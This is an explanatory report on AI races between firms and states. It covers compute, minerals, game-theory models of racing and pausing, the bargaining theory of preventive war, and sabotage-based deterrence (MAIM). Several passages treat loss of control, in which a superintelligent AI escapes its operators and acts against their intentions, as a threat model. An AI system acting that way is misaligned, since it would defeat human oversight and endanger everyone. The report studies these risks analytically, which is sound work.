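# Competition over AI, its escalation into conflict, and whether shared management can prevent it

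## What the rivals compete for and what sharing it would mean

Companies and states compete over artificial intelligence (AI) by trying to build more capable systems than their rivals and to secure the chips, minerals, electricity and skilled people those systems require. The competition becomes a race when each side goes faster, or takes more risk, because it fears the other will get there first. It escalates when each side answers the other's moves with more harmful ones. Some researchers and company leaders hope to prevent escalation through shared stewardship, a broad term for arrangements in which rivals jointly govern a technology or resource that each could pursue alone. Economists and political scientists have studied such arrangements for decades, mostly among states that limit weapons or share rivers and among people who fish the same waters, but the idea is new to AI. *Cooperating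 against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies endorsed pacing, deliberately holding the growth of AI capability to a speed that safety work can match. US and Chinese officials also met to discuss AI that year.

### Who competes, and for what

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. There are few of them, partly because they need so much compute, which is computing capacity, mainly specialised chips and the power to run them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives median estimates of the compute available to five developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million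 for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.

All five are American. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, places the United States and China far ahead of every other country and observes that private companies make the most consequential decisions outside China's state-directed laboratories. A government that wants to slow AI down or speed it up therefore has to work through firms with their own commercial aims.

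The US leads China by a wide margin in compute but a narrow one in capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries' models had traded first place several times since early 2025. Such scores are a rough measure, but so small a gap in capability despite a sevenfold gap in added compute suggests that know-how crosses borders more easily than chips do.

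China has the advantage in minerals. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), it refines more than 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths. Gallium is used in semiconductors, and since China restricted exports it has cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Competition over energy is more local. Data centres, which house the chips, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 in 2030, only around 3% of world demand. Developers compete for connections to particular grids, gas turbines and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The IEA expects this memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. The United States still has the most AI researchers, but Lynch reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

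Besides these inputs, rivals could compete for more powerful AI itself, which some governments consider worth far more than market share. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Advocates of racing expect such a system to provide a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubted that a narrow lead would be enough, since a laggard can copy the leader, steal from it or attack it. They also denied that states were yet in such a race. But a state that expects a decisive advantage has reason to hurry, even if it is wrong.

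### The steps of escalation

The mildest step is for a developer to rush because a rival might release first. It shortens its tests, or moves people and chips from safety research to capability research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, less obviously, safety researchers also lose time. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

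Next, one side withholds what the other needs. US export controls on advanced chips are the main example. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains the reasoning behind them. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The target can then retaliate, and China can do so because it dominates mineral refining. In April 2025, during a trade dispute that extended well beyond AI, China imposed export controls on seven heavy rare earths, and the IEA reports that some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production.

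The fourth step is sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a rival's training run or covert damage to its data centres. The fifth is open force. War has already disrupted data centres, though not because of a race over AI. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months after strikes in the Iran war. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are not evidence of whether a state would attack one to stop a rival's AI project.

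Commercial rivals seldom get past the first three steps. A company can rush, buy up scarce chips, cut a competitor off from its models and hit back when the competitor does the same, but it is subject to courts and police and has no army. It may also profit from its rivals. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, for example, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. States have no such authority above them, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists this among the main barriers to enforcing any agreement on AI. States can also skip steps, because a government that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first may see little reason to begin with milder measures such as tariffs.

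### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of a race. In both, sides A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers are their payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for either side is to race while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B races |
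|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

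The stag hunt is named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The game swaps the 5 and the 3, so racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. This is perhaps because the winner of a reckless race may suffer a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
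| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back brings A 5*p* on average and racing brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*, and the more A trusts B to hold back, the more A expects to gain by racing. So inspections and reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement has to change the payoffs.

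Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits competition over AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because it brings such risks of war and loss of control that neither state would want to race if the other held back. In their example, a state scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is even 12% likely to do so, and they conclude that verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect. The threshold is this low largely because racing alone scores only 2. If it scored 9, a state would need to think its rival at least 50% likely to hold back.

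Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while its rival races. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. But a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint still does better to race, because racing is just as good if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on their further claims that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

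A race can also leave both rivals better off than if they had both held back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers each earn 2 points per round and two safe ones each earn only 1, a pattern game theorists call deadlock. The risk of disaster makes this a dilemma. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so both do better if both are safe once the risk passes about 13%.

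Whether rivals race therefore depends heavily on how likely they think catastrophe is. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, racing but not pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, adds that one state's lead over the other and the size of the winner's advantage also matter, and that states act on the risk they perceive. *The Tragedy of Productivity* is pessimistic on this last point, arguing that leaders who see falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as merely possible, will accelerate. One rivalry may also contain several games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

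### What the word "resource" hides

The resources grouped together in talk of sharing AI behave quite differently. Chips and electricity are scarce, as fish are, and while one developer trains a model on a cluster of chips, nobody else can use it. But a fishery is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that each user's take depletes it. Its typical danger is that many users together take too much. A chip, by contrast, has an owner who can refuse access to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Attempts to keep others out do not fully succeed, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Still, the problem with chips is that some people are denied access, and the rules that fishing communities devised against overuse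 do not automatically help with that.

Knowledge can be copied without the original holder losing it. This is true of research methods and of model weights, the numbers set during training that contain a model's abilities. A thief who copies the weights gets the product without paying for the training, and the owner loses its lead, which may be what it values most. Sharing knowledge also can't be undone, so a state that has explained a method cannot withdraw it later, as it could stop shipping chips.

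The parties are either all safe from catastrophe or all at risk. Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a public harm because it threatens the developer and its rival alike, so each side is tempted to leave caution to the others. The fishery is a better comparison here, with the margin of safety as a stock that reckless developers deplete. The comparison is imperfect because the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most advanced developer, who can exhaust the whole margin even if all the others hold back.

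### Four degrees of shared stewardship

The lightest form of sharing is exchanging information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists options that include companies publishing research on threats and showing each other that they follow safety rules. Governments can also warn one another of accidents. These exchanges bind nobody. Because they mostly involve knowledge, the practical difficulty is sharing what makes models safer without also sharing what makes them more capable.

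A second degree is to agree limits and verify them, such as a cap on the computing power used to train any model. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both powers at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders' access to model weights and training. *The Manhattan Trap* answers that satellites can see a very large data centre without anyone's permission. However, they cannot see what the chips inside are doing. Other users also have much of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains, so a limit that covered only today's frontier developers would leave room for a newcomer.

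Rivals could go further and manage a supply together, with a common body that allocates chips or power, or holds a reserve of minerals. Members of the International Energy Agency did something similar in March 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, when they made their largest joint release of oil stocks. But they were allies with a shared interest in calming the market, while the United States and China would be dividing chips that each wants for itself.

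The fourth degree is to build AI jointly, in one project with common staff, compute and results. This would end the race among the members, though not with outsiders, and it would give every member knowledge it could later use alone. In joint management, the strongest kind of shared stewardship, a common body allocates or operates the resource itself. A common laboratory and a common chip supply are both forms of it.

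### How sharing is supposed to calm rivalry

Advocates expect four effects from such arrangements, each a change in the games described above. The first is less fear, because a state that can see its rival holding back has less need of a lead to protect itself. In the stag hunt, this raises *p* and can move both sides from the bad equilibrium to the good one, but it has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

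Detecting cheating earlier reduces its payoff. The detection lag is the time between a breach of an agreement and its discovery by the other parties. The longer it lasts, the greater the lead a cheat can build before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment. But monitoring that is close enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a state needs for its security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, attribute the rarity of arms control to this problem.

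Sharing the gains makes losing less frightening and winning less rewarding. Suppose that A and B, in the prisoner's dilemma, agree that whoever races ahead alone will hand over half of its payoff of 5. Racing alone then yields 2.5, as does being left behind, and holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. This works only if the winner keeps the agreement, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later be able to break it.

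Finally, sharing would make a state lose more by breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. A state that draws its chips from a common supply, or whose engineers work in a common laboratory, loses that access when it leaves. If this loss reduces the lone racer's payoff of 5 by more than 2, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But the same dependence gives each member leverage over the others, and a member that fears this leverage will try to escape it. For example, as China's export controls spread, advanced economies raised their commitments of public money to critical minerals to about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 total, according to the IEA.

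## Formal models of why rivals cut safety to get ahead

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer either races or holds back. Real developers can also drop some precautions and keep others, and how many they drop may depend on how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice, and several later models of AI races build on it.

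### A race between unequal teams

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

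A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or the maximum of 1 if Δ/*e* is higher.

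A lead of 0.2 therefore gives a safety of 0.2 when enmity is 1, and an 80% chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.4, the same lead gives a safety of 0.5. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It can expect the same payoff from losing (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by cutting. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would expect from losing. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution and still win.

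Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, all forms of shared stewardship. But safety in their model depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, and sharing technology can reduce both. If it halves both, the leader is as reckless as before.

### More rivals and more information

The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. With capabilities spread between 0 and 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

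| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make things worse in the first column because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each wins one time in five instead of half the time, so cutting safety is less likely to hurt it but raises its chance of winning by just as much. In the last column, more teams make things worse because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams on their own, and the average lead falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

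The middle column has an exception, which is that extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners. This happens because, when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

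Information is dangerous in this model because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has reason to take risks. Disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But once each team knows its own capability, learning its rivals' as well does not always increase the danger. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and capabilities up to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public.

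Luck changes the result further. In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the lower score win sometimes. They define the decisiveness of a race as how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% when it is 10. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harder competition between states that learn they are close.

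Some researchers expect a race to be decisive when the technology improves on an existing one, and much less so when developers have to search widely for something that works. AI development includes both kinds of work, so it is hard to say which result applies. They also describe how a false belief about a rival can drive a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

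All these results are about knowing who is ahead in a race without any agreement. They are a reason for caution about publishing capabilities, but they do not count against inspections that show whether a rival is keeping its promises. In practice, though, an inspection may also reveal who is ahead.

### When states can race or pause

Roussel and colleagues apply this approach to two states deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence. They replace the sliding scale of safety with two choices. A state that races has a safety of 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has a safety of 1. In their model, a pause only delays superintelligence, since one of the states still gets it in the end.

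The states' choices depend on four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a win, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured relative to a safe win, which has a value of 1. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, catastrophe can be much worse than a rival's victory. Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is how much luck affects the outcome.

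A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if

*C* ≥ (*Wq* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) − 1,

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. For two equal states (*q* = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. Below it, the only equilibrium is for both to race, even if both expect this to end badly. Above it they are in a trust game, the authors' name for a stag hunt. Once *C* passes about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

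The fourth outcome requires a gap between the states. Suppose that *C* is 2 and one state leads by 0.2. The frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused and 62% of the time if it paused while the laggard raced, so it prefers to pause. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Two equal states with the same fear of catastrophe could agree to pause, but with this gap a mutual pause is stable only if *C* is at least 3.6.

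The boundaries move in favour of pausing when states fear catastrophe more, winning matters less (lower *W*) or the outcome is more uncertain (higher *σ*). For equal states, reducing *W* to 0.7 or raising *σ* to 0.2 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Sharing the gains with the loser would reduce *W*.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They point to open letters signed by leading researchers, opinion polls, the declaration signed by 28 countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how any government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by its main rival, which is what *C* measures.

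### The dispute over payoffs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or will race. Supporters add that safety researchers need advanced systems both to study and to use in their research, so slowing the race would also slow progress on safety. Hunter Ash, quoted in the online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, says that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

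Even a state that worries about losing control may decide to race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. Abstaining would be the better choice if American restraint lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that restraint has such an effect, because a state that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

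The two sides mostly disagree about the payoffs. The table gives a state's payoff in each outcome. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back is the state's better choice. The first four rows follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions to the case for racing.

| | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone | Restraint needed from rival |
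|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never enough |
| The winner's advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their numbers to count, so the percentages are illustrations. The second row is still instructive. Making a mutual race more dangerous hurts both states but gives neither a reason to stop. Warnings about the dangers of a race do not answer the case for racing unless they also change how a state compares racing alone with mutual restraint. (If a mutual race became worse than submission, the game would change again. Each state would then want to race only if the other held back, a situation that game theorists call chicken.)

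A state that cares most about relative power would most like to race while its rival holds back, since mutual restraint leaves the rival as strong as before. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes instead that states care most about survival. It starts from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If superintelligence could defeat a great power's army, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. The paper argues that such an advantage could come only from a very rapid jump in capability, which is when methods of control are least likely to keep up. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, and a rival might attack before it was finished.

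*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly criticizes Aschenbrenner for apparently assuming that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm.

A defender of racing can reply that a state that races alone has time to be careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution. This would make racing alone more valuable, perhaps more valuable than mutual restraint, though extra time does not remove the danger of an attack or of a coup at home. The main dispute is therefore over how much a state would gain by racing alone, which game theory cannot settle.

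The results of more elaborate models also depend on what the payoffs include. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, include the returns that states earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about when it will arrive. According to Roussel and colleagues, both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game can appear in that model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

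### When safety research backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that sharing safety research can fail to reduce the danger of a disaster, and can even increase it, although everyone wants to avoid one. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which gives it a better chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely. If researchers make the powerful version safer, states that had been holding it back may decide to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. In the model, though, states take more risk in what they deploy and do not speed up their research.

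In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state deploys anything at first, and if the trailing state catches up, both use the modest version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4%. If safety research lowers the risk per use from 22% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements reduce the overall chance, but it is still about 5% when the risk per use has fallen to 5%.

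Sharing safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals, because bitter enemies are more likely to be using the most dangerous version of the technology already, in which case making it safer is a pure gain. But moderate rivals are the most likely to agree to share. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

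In the model, a close race is also not always the most dangerous kind. The danger rises as the laggard catches up when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance. But a laggard that hates to lose and is capable enough to win by cutting corners is more dangerous while it is behind, because after catching up it can compete with a version it understands better. Helping such a laggard catch up could make the race safer, but helping a weak one could turn it into a serious and reckless competitor.

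Sharing other kinds of knowledge may work better than sharing safety research. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Under some conditions, both sides gain enough to keep the bargain without anyone enforcing it. The leader gives its knowledge in exchange for restraint, whereas rivals can use free safety research without agreeing to anything.

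### Where the numbers come from

None of these authors estimated a model from data on real AI projects. Armstrong and colleagues chose an even spread of capabilities for simplicity, and they assumed that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. That tradeoff is too pessimistic for precautions that also make a product more useful, and perhaps too optimistic for a safety problem that would take years to solve. Nobody has measured enmity, which the model represents on a scale from 0 to 1, between real rivals such as OpenAI and Google or the United States and China.

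The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The researchers gave opinions about where AI will lead and were not asked how much danger a race would add. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the cost of catastrophe at which two equal states could keep to a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge two simplifications. The model treats each state as a single rational actor, although a government facing an election may value a quick success more than its country should. It also ends when the first superintelligence appears, although the loser might go on to build its own.

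The predictions about who takes risks are easier to test than the percentages. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, as capable laggards do in Stafford and colleagues' model, but the experimenters had set the payoffs.

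## Why a race could end in sabotage or war

In the race models, a state that falls behind can take more risks or accept defeat. A real state could also attack its rival or the rival's AI project. Political scientists have long studied why states fight rivals that are gaining on them, and some researchers now apply their theories to AI.

### The security dilemma

States have no higher authority to protect them, so each must protect itself, often in ways that make others less safe. A country that arms itself against invasion also becomes better able to invade. Its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions and arms too, so both spend money without becoming safer. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examined when this dilemma is severe and when it is mild.

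According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, because a state can then protect itself without threatening anyone. It is also milder when the means of defence look different from the means of attack, because a state can then show that it only wants to protect itself. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon is meant for attack or defence.

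Outsiders usually can't tell whether an AI system is meant for civilian or military use. A data centre can train a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix or for hackers to exploit. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that inspectors could not separate them without seeing a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware.

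It is less clear whether AI favours attack. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that it would favour defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting expose them. AI would also help hackers break into military systems, but a commander who suspects that the army's own systems have been hacked may be less willing to start a war.

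The security dilemma is better at explaining why rivals arm than why they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that even frightened states have reason to avoid a war that will harm them both.

### Why war needs an explanation

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whether it won or not. Each then expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If one state were stronger, it would get a larger share, but there would still be divisions that both preferred to war. Explaining a war therefore means explaining why the two sides did not agree on such a division.

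Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. One is hidden information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve and has reason to bluff, so one may demand more than the other will give. A state that leads in AI might play down its progress to avoid an attack or exaggerate it to win concessions, and a rival that knows this has little reason to believe what the state says about its progress.

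The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which one side will later be able to break the bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, presents this as the more serious danger.

Some people think of superintelligence as a prize that nobody can divide. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that war over such a prize is a case of the second explanation, the commitment problem, rather than a third. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

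Better information can prevent a war that bluffing would have caused, but it does not solve a commitment problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became surer of what Hitler wanted and went to war partly because of what it had learned. Similarly, inspections that revealed a rival's growing lead in AI could make an attack more likely.

### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One is stronger now but expects its rival to overtake it, perhaps by completing a much more capable AI. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize in both periods, but the war does it damage worth 0.05 per period, so on average it can expect 0.65 per period.

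The rising state wants to avoid war, but it can offer at most the entire first-period prize now. By the second period, the declining state would have only a 20% chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth 0.15 to it after subtracting the losses from fighting. The rising state would then have no reason to give it more than 0.15, whatever it promised earlier.

| The declining state's choice | First period | Second period | Total |
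|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Accept peace without a guarantee | at most 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Accept peace with a guaranteed share | at most 1 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

Without a guarantee, the declining state fights, which leaves both sides worse off. If war also takes 0.05 per period from the rising state, that state expects only 0.50 in total. It would do better to give up the first prize and 0.35 of the second, which would leave it with 0.65. But the declining state can accept this offer only if the rising state cannot take the 0.35 back. In this theory, sharing prevents war only if it is hard to reverse.

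As Fearon explains, the declining state in the example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. It may fight without expecting an attack, so assurances of good intentions would not help.

The shift in power also has to be large and fast. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, it could expect 0.35 in the second period without any guarantee, and peace would hold. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version, the declining state makes the offers and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present. War then follows if

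Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when they let their rivals take compensating territory. Rivals in AI would find it harder to choose what to give. The leader can't take back knowledge it has shared, but that knowledge loses value as the leader develops better models and methods. A continuing supply of chips or access to the newest models would keep its value, but the leader could cut it off. A convincing guarantee would have to stay valuable as the technology advances and be impossible for the leader to withdraw.

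Sharing in small steps would also be safer. A state that receives a source of power can use it to demand more, so the giver may prefer to fight before giving anything. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which this problem never leads to war as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, though a single large transfer can lead to war.

History gives the theory some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the theory predicts rising states will keep the peace while they grow, which Germany and Japan did not do in the Second World War.

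### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI, and that a standoff of this kind is already taking shape. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attacker can expect devastating retaliation.

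They argue that a state with superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it and would endanger them all if it lost control. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and they could do so by methods ranging from covert interference with training to physical damage to data centres. A state that expects such sabotage should therefore not try to build superintelligence.

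Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not rely on retaliation, since the sabotage comes before the rival has done any harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that it therefore does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. That is true for deterring a bid for dominance, but a state that wants to deter sabotage by threatening punishment has to know whom to punish. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, which makes them tempting even if they will probably fail.

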